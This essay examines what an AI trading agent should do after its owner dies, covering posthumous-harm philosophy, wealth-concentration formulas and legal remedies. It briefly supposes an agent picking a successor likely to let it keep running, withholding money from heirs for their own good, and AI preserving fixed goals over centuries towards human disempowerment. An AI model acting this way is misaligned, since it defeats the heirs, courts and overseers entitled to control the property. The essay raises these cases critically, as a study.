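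Ruth could also add a second principal while she is alive. In another example from Potham and Harms, a principal tells the AI to treat a friend as a principal too. The AI warns that this may be a bad idea, but obeys once the principal confirms the order. If two principals disagree, the AI chooses the option with less impact, and it refuses to remove a principal unless all of them understand and agree. If Ruth added her nephew Daniel, he couldn't remove her by himself when she developed dementia, and the agent would still have a principal after her death. But he would also have immediate power over her money, so it may be safer to name him as a successor who takes over only after her death.

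How the AI agent stores information about Ruth affects how easily she can be replaced. Potham and Harms list several options, including written instructions, an external memory and the model's own weights. Someone could change a name in written instructions within minutes, but removing Ruth from the weights might require retraining the model.

Their paper proposes research but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that anyone can train an AI this way. Such an AI would also be only as good as its principal. In one of their examples, the AI warns its principal against killing a burglar but obeys when the principal insists. A corrigible agent that passed to a dishonest successor would help that person as readily as an honest one, so courts would still have to supervise executors.

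### Whether obeying the heirs betrays the owner

Suppose Ruth spent years telling her AI agent that she wanted her savings to grow and that her daughter wastes money. On day 41, the agent starts taking orders from that daughter. Ruth might reasonably call this a betrayal, particularly since it happens when she can no longer object. People who expect this may tell their agents less while they are alive.

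One reply is that owners can name a successor. If Ruth doesn't trust her daughter, she can choose Daniel, or a lawyer or trust company, as her executor, and she can leave the money to someone else or put it in a trust with conditions. An executor has to carry out a valid will even if the heirs dislike it, so an AI agent that obeys the executor is still following the decisions Ruth made through legal means. Whether her other wishes should still count is a separate question.

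This reply works only for owners who had a real chance to choose. Many people die without a will, and an AI agent's owner may not know to name a successor. Companies could ask customers to name one when they first let an agent trade without approval. They should also ask again every few years, since the person named may have died or fallen out with the owner.

The AI agent shouldn't choose the successor. An agent told to save forever would have a reason to pick whoever was most likely to let it continue, and it could justify that choice as a prediction of what Ruth would want. If Ruth named no successor, the agent should take orders only from someone a court has appointed.

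The AI agent can obey a successor about money and still be loyal to Ruth in other ways. It can keep her medical worries from a curious cousin, and it can tell the executor honestly what she said she wanted, along with any complaints about her daughter that help explain the will. The executor can then consider her wishes wherever the will leaves a choice.

Ruth's AI agent should therefore stop trading as soon as it has good evidence of her death, tell the people she named, and wait for her successor or executor. It should keep making only the payments needed to protect her property, if she authorized them in advance. Stopping also ends the daily log-ins to her brokerage account, so if nobody ever comes forward, the dormancy period can run and the state can eventually hold the money for her heirs.

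## Whether the wishes of the dead should still count

Ruth's executor must carry out her will, but that legal duty doesn't settle what the living owe the dead. Suppose Ruth left four wishes. She wanted to be buried beside her parents, although her daughter would prefer cremation. She wanted Daniel to have $50,000 and a wetland charity to have $500,000. And she wanted somebody to manage the rest of her money, with no end date.

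### The Epicurean argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that death is nothing to us. The reason that Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, gives is that good and evil require awareness, which death ends. While we exist, death hasn't come, and once it has come we no longer exist. Epicurus was writing about death itself, but philosophers have extended the argument to whatever happens afterwards. It has four steps:

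1. Nobody can suffer a harm at a time when they don't exist.
2. A person stops existing at death.
3. An event can't harm anyone before it happens.
4. So nothing that happens after a person's death can harm that person.

This version doesn't rely on Epicurus's claim about awareness, which has well-known counterexamples. Heathwood's survey of the debate, *Posthumous Harm* (2025), recounts one from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, but are polite to his face. He never finds out and never feels any worse, yet many people would call this a misfortune. But he is alive when his friends betray him, whereas Ruth would no longer exist to be harmed when her daughter had her cremated.

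Epicurus nevertheless left a detailed will that provided for yearly celebrations of his birthday. Cicero, the Roman politician and philosopher, saw this as a contradiction. Warren, in *Epicurus' Dying Wishes*, finds the objection strong, because Epicurus measured everything by a person's own pleasure and pain, and nothing in the will could give him either once he was dead. The objection is easier to answer for someone who cares about other people for their own sake. Ruth, for example, can want Daniel to have $50,000 because it will be good for him.

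### Whether later events can harm the living person

In 1984 the philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg each rejected the third step, arguing that an event after death can harm the person who was alive earlier. According to Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, Pitcher defined a harm as something contrary to a person's more important desires and interests. Bishop Berkeley, an eighteenth-century philosopher, had a son who died at 14. Pitcher thought that if the boy had had an incurable condition from birth and Berkeley had died first, Berkeley would still have had the misfortune, throughout his years as a father, of having a son who was going to die young.

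Pitcher denied that this means the future causes changes in the past. If a woman smokes what she says is her last cigarette and then smokes one more five years later, the later cigarette makes it true that the first wasn't her last, but it doesn't change the first. In the same way, a cremation would make it true that Ruth, while alive, had a wish that was going to fail. Heathwood finds this part of the theory sound.

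*The interests of the dead* quotes Ernest Partridge's reply to an earlier version of Feinberg's view: "Nothing happens to the dead." He argued that no later event can alter any moment of a completed life, and that an interest has to belong to someone. Feinberg had suggested that a person's interests could survive and be harmed themselves, but he gave this up in 1984 because it treated each interest as a little person. Partridge's argument has less force against Feinberg's later view, on which the interest belongs to the living Ruth. But if every moment of Ruth's life would have been the same to her either way, it is still hard to explain how a cremation made that life worse.

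Joan Callahan objected that if an undertaker's careless mistake after Ruth's death harms her while she is alive, the undertaker would seem blameworthy years before making it. This objection is fairly weak because, as Raymond Belliotti pointed out, blame can begin with the act even if the harm comes earlier.

Hauskeller objects more convincingly that, on Pitcher's view, how well someone's life went is never settled. Suppose an author's great unpublished book burns after the author dies, someone finds a copy 200 years later, and the world forgets it after 1,000 years. The author's life would turn out to have been bad, then good, then bad again. Defenders can say that only the final verdict was ever true, but then no one could know how well any ambitious person's life had gone. The problem is much smaller for wishes about burial, which are usually settled within weeks.

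### Whether past desires have any weight

Even if Pitcher is right about timing, Ruth no longer wants anything. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who had longed to be a poet when young but no longer cares about it, and asked whether the old desire is any reason to write poems now. Richard Brandt had given a similar case, in which a six-year-old boy wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. Few people would think he had a reason to go if, at fifty, he no longer wanted to.

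These cases threaten Pitcher's argument because every wish about what happens after death is a past desire by the time anyone can fulfil it. One reply Heathwood considers is that some desires count only if they last, as when someone wants to go for a walk later only if they still feel like it. Ruth's burial wish isn't like that, since she knew she would have no desires by then. But suppose the boy had insisted that he should ride even if he no longer wanted to. It still seems that he would have no reason to ride.

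Another reply is that the boy changed his mind, whereas Ruth never did. Heathwood doubts this too, because the boy's desire would seem just as unimportant if he had lost it through a blow to the head. But the man of fifty is alive and has newer wishes about his birthday, which may be why the old one seems to count for nothing. Dworkin and Dresser faced the same kind of conflict in Margo's case, because she was still alive. Ruth has no newer wishes to outweigh her old ones.

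A third reply is that ignoring the old desire is a harm, but one that lies in the past, where people tend to care less about it. In a case of Parfit's, a patient learns that he either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. He will remember neither, and he hopes for the ten hours, since they would be over. This reply preserves the theory, but it has the serious drawback that if an executor can disregard past harms, Ruth's executor can disregard the harm to her.

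### Reasons that don't depend on harm

The living may have reasons to respect Ruth's wishes even if nothing can harm her. Suppose her daughter promised her the burial. Hauskeller thinks breaking the promise would wrong Ruth without harming her. You can't harm someone who isn't there, just as you can't kick them, but you can still wrong them, much as you can speak ill of them. An Epicurean could reply that a person must also exist for anyone to violate their rights, but the daughter who made the promise is still alive.

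A promise binds only the person who made it, and the law often leaves keeping it to that person's conscience. Lam observes in *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead* that a widow breaks no law if she remarries after promising her dying husband that she wouldn't. Businesses also feel free to ignore what their dead founders wanted. Yet the law enforces dead people's wishes about their personal wealth, which Lam finds hard to reconcile with these cases.

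The wishes of the dead may count partly because honoring them serves the living. Partridge argued that people who ignore wills weaken their own hope that anyone will respect theirs. Alfred Nobel, for example, might not have left his fortune for prizes if he had expected his relatives to keep it. Ruth could also enjoy her last years more if she trusted her daughter to look after the burial and the gifts. A rule against remarriage would also comfort some people, but the harm to their widows and widowers would be far greater.

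This reason supports a general practice of respecting wills, but not obeying every order in them. People who write wills also live with the wills of earlier generations, so they would want a rule that gives them some influence after death without letting their ancestors control them.

Accepting a gift on terms creates another kind of duty. According to Warren, some of Epicurus's followers weren't Athenian citizens and couldn't inherit land, so his will left his property to two citizens on condition that they let the school use its garden. In return, they would eventually get a house. Keeping the house and evicting the school would have been unfair whether or not it could harm Epicurus.

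The duty to follow a dead person's wishes depends on consent. Leaman (2009) discusses someone who inherits a house on condition that it never leaves the family, and treats it as relevant whether the heir agreed. An heir who agreed would be at fault for selling. But a grandchild who inherits the house fifty years later never agreed, and it would be odd if one person's consent could bind every later owner.

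Walter Ott's *Are There Duties To The Dead* (Philosophy Now, 2012) asks whether a son must keep his dead mother's laundromat going. Ott denies that there are any duties to the dead. If the son took the business on the understanding that he would run it, he may still owe something to the staff and customers who relied on that. This would give him a reason to close it carefully, but not to run it for the rest of his life.

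### Jefferson's nineteen years and Mill's century

On 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Jefferson concluded that the dead have neither powers nor rights over the earth. He argued that an heir receives land because society's law grants it, not because the dead owner had a natural right to pass it on. Historian Herbert Sloan, in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993), considers the basic idea commonplace at the time.

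Jefferson was more original in giving it a number. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and argued that no debt, law or constitution could rightly bind people for longer. He applied the principle to land that earlier generations had given permanently to churches, hospitals and colleges. He argued that lawmakers could authorize such gifts for their own time "but no longer". People live longer now, so the same calculation would give a longer period.

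Jefferson also anticipated the reply that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that they can't easily assemble, that factions and bribery get in the way, and that a law that expires is therefore easier to manage than one that people must repeal.

*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Madison's answer, which was that the living inherit the improvements the dead made as well as the land itself, and can meet the resulting obligation only by doing what the dead asked in return. This argument works well for a harbour or a hospital. It also suggests a limit, because nobody should owe more for an inheritance than it is worth to them.

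John Stuart Mill took a middle position in *The Principles of Political Economy*. He treated the power to leave property by will as part of owning it, but would restrict that power where it conflicted with humanity's lasting interests. Some people work harder because they hope to found a family that stays rich forever, but Mill thought the damage from arrangements that keep wealth in a family this way outweighed that benefit.

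In 1869 Mill applied the same approach to endowments, funds left for a purpose such as a school. The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* reports that he wanted the state to leave any lawful scheme alone for 50 to 100 years, however eccentric. Otherwise, officials with conventional tastes might suppress an original idea before anyone could see whether it worked. After that period, the state could revise the scheme but should stay as close to the founder's purpose as efficiency allowed. The reviewer liked the principle but thought 30 to 40 years was long enough to expose a silly plan.

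The reviewer's shorter period seems better for a school, since one generation of pupils is enough to judge the school by. A longer period might suit a wetland, where trees take decades to grow.

### What the views support for Ruth's four wishes

| Ruth's wish | If later events can harm the living Ruth | If only promises, terms and the interests of the living matter | If the earth belongs to the living |
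|---|---|---|---|
| Burial beside her parents | Follow it | Follow it | Follow it if the living choose to |
| $50,000 for Daniel | Pay | Pay | Pay, because the law gives it to him |
| $500,000 for the wetland | Follow it, especially if this was her own project | Follow it while the charity holds the gift on her terms | Follow it for a limited time |
| Open-ended management of the rest | Follow it only if management itself mattered to her | It binds managers only while they agree to serve | End it after a limited time |

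The views differ least over Daniel's gift. He is alive to benefit from it, and once he has the money, no one needs to consult Ruth's wishes again. The burial is nearly as easy to settle because it costs little and is soon over, although her daughter's feelings also matter.

Defenders of posthumous harm disagree about whether destroying the wetland after Ruth's death would harm her. In an example of Parfit's, he meets a stranger who has a disease that is probably fatal, hopes the stranger will be cured, and never learns that the stranger recovered. The recovery doesn't seem to make Parfit's own life go better, so perhaps only desires about one's own life count. Heathwood mentions an alternative that counts a person's aims, which are the things they tried to bring about. The wetland's destruction could defeat one of Ruth's aims if she spent twenty years restoring it, but probably not if she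 picked the charity from a list. The charity would still have to honour the terms on which it took her money.

The management order has the weakest support because managing money is usually a means to something else. If Ruth wanted the money managed so that her daughter would be secure, giving it to her daughter may fulfil the wish better than managing it forever. The order has a stronger claim if Ruth cared about growth itself, as an accumulation mandate might suggest. But some philosophers don't count desires for things that aren't worth wanting, such as counting the blades of grass on a lawn, and her executor would have to decide whether endless growth is worth wanting.

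### Limits that defenders of the dead can accept

Someone who fully agrees with Pitcher can still accept a time limit. Feinberg compared the interests that survive a death to the debts and claims of an estate, and an estate eventually closes. Defenders need only admit that, over time, Ruth's instructions become a worse guide to what she cared about, because she chose them for the world she knew. They can still think she matters just as much after a century.

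Carrying out a wish can also stop serving its purpose when circumstances change. An English endowment for a yearly sermon against witchcraft in Huntingdonshire was still paying for it after belief in witches had died out. The founder presumably wanted to protect people from a danger, and continuing the sermon did nothing to achieve that. If the wetland dried up, paying for its ducks would be just as pointless, and moving the money to another wetland would be more faithful to Ruth.

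The needs of the living set a third limit. Under Pitcher's theory, a defeated wish is a harm that other harms can outweigh. If Ruth's daughter needed $200,000 for medical treatment, few defenders of the wishes of the dead would let her die to keep a fund under management. The dead also outnumber the living by more than ten to one, so if their wishes counted equally, the living could do very little with their own lives.

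In the past, living people had to carry out every order from the dead, and they helped enforce these limits because they could refuse, resign or reinterpret the order. One nineteenth-century writer suggested that a preacher could honestly take the witchcraft money and give a sermon on how superstition had misled the founder. An AI agent that follows Ruth's order exactly would remove this check. That could help when relatives are lazy or greedy, since the agent could make sure Daniel got his $50,000. But it makes Jefferson's point about repeal more important for an order with no end. When a human manager retires, somebody has to decide whether to continue, but an AI agent can go on for a century without anyone making that decision.

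## Whether an AI should keep accumulating wealth for a dead owner

Whether Ruth's AI agent should keep saving depends first on why she was saving, because most reasons for saving end or change when the saver dies.

### What the saving was for

The most common reason people accumulate wealth is probably to spend it themselves later. Ruth told her AI agent to spend nothing until she said so, which suggests she expected to say so one day. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell cites an estimate that around half of the wealth people leave behind is money they hadn't spent because they died sooner than they had planned for. If Ruth was saving for her old age, her death removes the reason to keep saving, and the money should go to her executor.

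If Ruth was saving for her daughter, the AI agent should also hand the money over, unless the heir is a small child or can't manage it. Trammell expects more owners to restrict their heirs' access to money as AI replaces work, because a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back from wages. Ruth could set such limits with an ordinary trust, whose trustee can see when her daughter needs an operation. But the longer the wait, the less such saving benefits anyone the owner knew. *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (Lam 2019) describes the railroad industrialist Wellington Burt, whose descendants waited 91 years because he tied up his wealth until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime.

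A charitable cause can also justify waiting. If Ruth's $500,000 for the wetland grew at 5% a year, it would reach about $1.3 million in 20 years and might buy more land. But the same reasoning applies in year 20 and year 40, so an AI agent that always compares spending now with spending more later may never spend. The owner has to set a date or a condition for spending, such as the neighbouring farm coming up for sale. Without either, the executor should give the money to the charity and let its staff decide when to use it.

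The hard case is an owner who wanted growth for its own sake. Suppose Ruth had written that she cared about her fund continuing to grow after her death and never being spent, perhaps because she thought of it as a monument. That purpose would survive her death and would never be complete.

Often it won't be clear from the order which of these the owner had in mind. The AI agent should then assume that she was saving for her own use, and stop saving. If that assumption is wrong, the executor can restart it, whereas an agent that wrongly continues may keep the money from her heirs for decades.

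### The argument for carrying on

In the hard case, the argument for continuing has four premises:

1. Ruth ordered her AI agent to keep saving after her death.
2. An aligned AI does what its principal wants.
3. What Ruth wanted still counts now that she is dead.
4. Nobody has a better claim to decide what happens to the money.

The first premise is true only because the example makes it true. Ruth's original order didn't mention her death.

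The second is roughly the definition of intent alignment, but it doesn't show that Ruth was entitled to everything she wanted. For example, a loyal human manager would not hide Ruth's income from the tax office.

The third argument is weaker for money than for a burial. Lam imagines a law that lets people vote in every future election by writing a "perpetual vote" into their wills. Almost everyone would reject it, because the dead don't live with the results and can't learn anything new. Lam thinks the same reasons count against letting the dead direct wealth.

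The comparison is imperfect because a dead person's vote always dilutes the votes of the living, while a fund that never spends takes no food or housing from anyone, and its investments pay for factories that other people use. Workers may even gain, as in Trammell's example, where plentiful hammers raise the wages of the people who use them. These benefits count in favour of the miser, but the fund still votes its shares and chooses which companies get money, and Trammell expects the benefit to workers to disappear once machines can do the work without them.

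The fourth premise is false in Ruth's case. Her creditors and heirs have a claim to the money, so an AI agent that refuses to release it is withholding other people's property. The premise could be true only if she had lawfully given the money away, for example to a trust whose purpose is growth, in a state that allows such trusts. Whether the law should allow them depends on what would happen if many people set them up.

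### How obedient savers come to own more

If every AI agent obeys its owner, wealth shifts over time towards the owners who ordered saving. In *Machine intelligence and capital* (2014), Christiano argued that if some people invest almost everything they have while others spend, the spenders' share of wealth falls a little each year, until the most patient people hold nearly all of it.

This hasn't happened, and Christiano gives four reasons:

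- Each generation has its own values, which its parents only partly control.
- Most of the world's income goes to wages, so the owner of 1% of the capital receives only about 0.3% of the income.
- Governments tax large fortunes.
- Owners die, and their managers and heirs want somewhat different things.

AI could weaken all four. Owners could choose their machines' values and would also collect the income that used to be paid as wages. Machines that won political rights might resist redistribution. An AI manager could share its owner's aims exactly and never need replacing. Christiano considered all this plausible but far from certain.

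A living saver may fall ill, have a grandchild or lose interest in saving, but Ruth is dead and will never change her order. Trammell expects the future to belong to people who start rich, save most, invest for long-run growth and can commit themselves and their heirs to continue. AI may be very good at keeping such commitments.

Suppose that funds under dead owners' orders hold 1% of all wealth and grow by 8% a year, while other wealth grows by 5%. Both might earn the same return, with the living spending the difference. If *s* is the funds' starting share, *g* their growth rate and *h* the growth rate of other wealth, then their share after *t* years is:

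s(1 + g)^t / [s(1 + g)^t + (1 − s)(1 + h)^t]

The funds' share reaches one half when *t* = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h)). With these numbers that is ln 99 / ln(1.08/1.05), or about 163 years. The share grows slowly at first, reaching only 4% after 50 years and 14% after 100. If AI sped up the whole economy, so that the funds grew by 30% a year and other wealth by 20%, the funds would hold half after about 57 years.

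The funds' share stays level if they release a fraction *d* of their money each year for living people to spend, where (1 − d)(1 + g) = 1 + h. This fraction is about 2.8% in the slower case and about 7.7% in the faster one.

### What the formula omits

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the slower case. It treats money that leaves the funds as spent.

| Change | Years until the funds hold half of all wealth |
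|---|---|
| None | 163 |
| The funds start with 0.01% of wealth instead of 1% | 327 |
| 0.1% of other wealth comes under new orders each year as more owners die | 108 |
| Taxes, theft and technical failures take 1% of the funds each year | 254 |
| Returns fall, so the funds grow by 4% and other wealth by 1% | 157 |

The starting share is a guess, and today's share is probably far below 1%. New deaths can raise the share greatly, because each one can add a fund that never spends. Taxes and theft lower it. If 2.8% of the funds ended each year for any reason, the average fund would last 36 years and the share would stop growing. Many AI agents would probably not last that long, because a cancelled card or a closed account can easily stop them.

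Falling returns matter less than one might expect, because the gap comes from what living people spend. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht objects that capital income can far exceed wages only if the return on capital always exceeds depreciation plus whatever savers require for putting off spending, which Albrecht calls an extreme assumption. This is a good objection to the idea that wealth can grow without limit, but an AI agent under Ruth's order requires no return to put off spending. If returns fell so low that living people stopped saving, the agent would keep saving, and its share would grow faster.

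Saving from wages also helps the living keep up with a dead owner's growing wealth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that while AI remains a tool, scarce human work will attract more and more capital. Once AI can replace that work, physical capital such as computers and robots becomes the bottleneck, which favours whoever already owns it.

Politics is the hardest factor to model. Any government short of money would be tempted to take some from funds that held 14% of the country's wealth, but those funds could also pay for a lot of lobbying. Few fortunes have gone 163 years without a war, a revolution or a spendthrift heir.

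### The dispute over gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute gradual disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay rich by today's standards but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the absolute form, they struggle to afford land, energy and food. People now steer the economy mainly by working and buying. In the United States, wages account for about 60% of output and consumer spending for about 70%. A fund that only reinvests buys no consumer goods, so if such funds held half of all wealth, the result would look much like relative disempowerment.

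*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic argument for gradual disempowerment unconvincing. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The essay argues that wealth and power will probably end up with a small number of people, and that this is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power while AI stays technically aligned. This is partly because powerful people could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would change course if they didn't like the answer.

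This is a good reply for owners who are alive. It doesn't work for Ruth, because no adviser can warn her and she can't change course. Her case also helps answer the essay's question of why competition would ever lead AI systems to own capital. The author points out that a person can compete perfectly well by letting an AI make money without oversight or check-ins. Ruth had almost exactly this arrangement until day 0, when her death left an AI agent in control of the capital, although nobody had given it property rights and no competitor had forced her to give up control.

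*The Veto Variable* also describes a route that doesn't require competition, in which a single AI with the correct goal of improving people's welfare finds it worthwhile to leave them with authority in name only. An AI agent that kept Ruth's money from her daughter for the daughter's own good would be a small example.

Advisers can still warn everybody else, though. Ruth's daughter has three million at stake, and in the example the living start with 99% of the wealth and all of the votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations run by AI, makes a similar point in answer to the objection that they would hasten human disempowerment: people would still elect governments and regulate AI. It adds that taxes might distort an AI's behaviour less than a person's, because an AI may not care about leisure. Ruth's agent fits that description, since it would try just as hard to save after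 a tax as before.

The living may not use this power in time. From the late seventeenth century, English judges used a rule against perpetuities to limit how long a dead owner could control property, in practice to roughly 100 years. According to Lam, Delaware repealed its version for everything except land in 1995, Alaska followed in 1997, and other states then competed for rich customers. The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free* reports that the states that weakened the rule had gained an estimated $100 billion in trust business by 2003, and that 28 states now let trusts last forever or nearly so. Nobody had to deceive the legislators, because each state gained business at once, while most of the burden falls on people who aren't born yet. This happened without any AI, under the same kind of pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

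Another proposal is to give every person an AI representative that bargains on their behalf. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* says this would help a little, but its author expects companies and states to have representatives too, with more computing power and better coordination. The author thinks people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

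When an owner has died, the representative is the problem. Ruth's AI agent represents her faithfully, but she is dead and it represents no one else. If representatives kept their say in decisions after their owners died, the result would be close to Lam's perpetual vote. Living people would do better with representatives of their own. An agent working for Ruth's daughter, for example, could search for forgotten accounts and prepare a claim to the money.

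*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A weaker version of this criticism applies to the 163-year figure, which holds only if the same AI agents, or faithful successors, keep working through every change in technology.

### How AI could preserve a goal past its owner's death

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could keep working towards a fixed goal for an extremely long time. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task as well and as cheaply as a person.

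In the past, death helped stop anyone from fixing a goal permanently, because a ruler's successor had different ideas. Finnveden and colleagues cite an argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an opposing analysis, which found that the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged. Either way, an AI system doesn't age, and if copies of it were kept in several places, the others could survive an accident to any one of them.

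Keeping an AI loyal to a goal is harder than storing the goal. Digital error correction can keep a text intact for millions of years, but a system that learns may change what it cares about. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system for each difficult decision, telling it only what it needs to know, and letting it decide. Several copies with different experiences could also vote. In Ruth's case, a copy of her agent saved on day 0 could judge in 2126 whether a purchase fitted her order.

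This would prevent the drift that Hu and Fangting fear in AI agents without owners. It would also preserve every gap and mistake in the order, because a copy from day 0 has no more information about Ruth's wishes than the original had.

A fund like Ruth's would still be much easier to stop than the institutions Finnveden and colleagues describe. They claim a lifespan of millions of years only for an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and defend. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. Ruth's agent needs a server, a model and people willing to trade with it, and it has no military force to defend it.

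Finnveden and colleagues think some stability is acceptable. They suggest that an institution might resist every change except those from sources people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A dead owner's instruction could work this way too if living people kept the power to end it.

### Four ways to end the saving

#### Expiry dates

Catanzaro (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Dead Hands* that reformers who weakened the old limits on dead owners' control did not anticipate technology that could carry out an owner's intentions after death, and urges lawmakers to reconsider those reforms.

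A fixed limit works well only if the lawmaker guesses the growth rate correctly. After 100 years, the funds would hold 14% of all wealth in the slower example and 97% in the faster one. With a limit of 21 years, the figures would be under 2% and about 5%. A law could instead end a fund once it had doubled relative to other wealth, which would take about 25 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. Owners could avoid either kind of limit by moving their trusts to a state without one.

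#### Renewal by a living person

Under this rule, a living person must sign every ten years for the saving to continue, so a forgotten fund would end by itself. To keep the funds' share of wealth constant, people would have to turn down about a quarter of renewals in the slower case and 55% in the faster one.

Whether the AI's instructions are renewed depends largely on who has to sign. A bank that earns fees from the fund would always sign, and a daughter who stood to receive the money probably never would, so someone with no stake, such as a judge, is better. Renewal works particularly well when the money is for a cause, such as protecting a wetland, because the person signing can check whether the wetland still exists.

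#### Forced distribution

US charitable foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell suggests a minimum spending rate for individuals too. A 5% rule would shrink the funds' share in the slower case. In the faster case the share would still grow, but it would take about 160 years to reach half instead of 57. Trammell adds that foundations can largely get around the rule, and that a 5% minimum will have very little effect if AI pushes returns far above that rate.

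The form of the payout also matters. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare paying citizens an income with giving them capital of their own, which leaves them less dependent on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines. They raise the possibility that concentrated ownership harms everyone else because the richest could use automated forces to gain political power. On this view, a fund should release shares rather than cash. But a payout rule alone still leaves the remaining wealth managed under the dead owner's instructions.

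#### Refusal by the AI

An AI company could train its models to stop following open-ended instructions to save money once there is good evidence that the owner has died, and to wait for an executor. This needs no new law, and it may be the only one of the four remedies that works for bitcoin in self-custody.

Owners who wanted their wealth to grow forever would look for a model that would comply, and some would find one among the models anyone can download. If nine in ten AI agents refused, the funds run by the rest would start with 0.1% of all wealth instead of 1%, and would hold half of it after about 245 years instead of 163. Refusal by most agents would therefore give legislators more time to act, but legislation would still be needed.

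The AI only needs to refuse Ruth's actual order, because her executor can do the rest. If she had wanted growth for its own sake and had put the money in a lawful trust, an expiry date would fit better. At 5% a year, her $3 million would grow to about $10 million in 25 years. The trustee would then pay it to whoever she had named, or to her heirs if she had named nobody.
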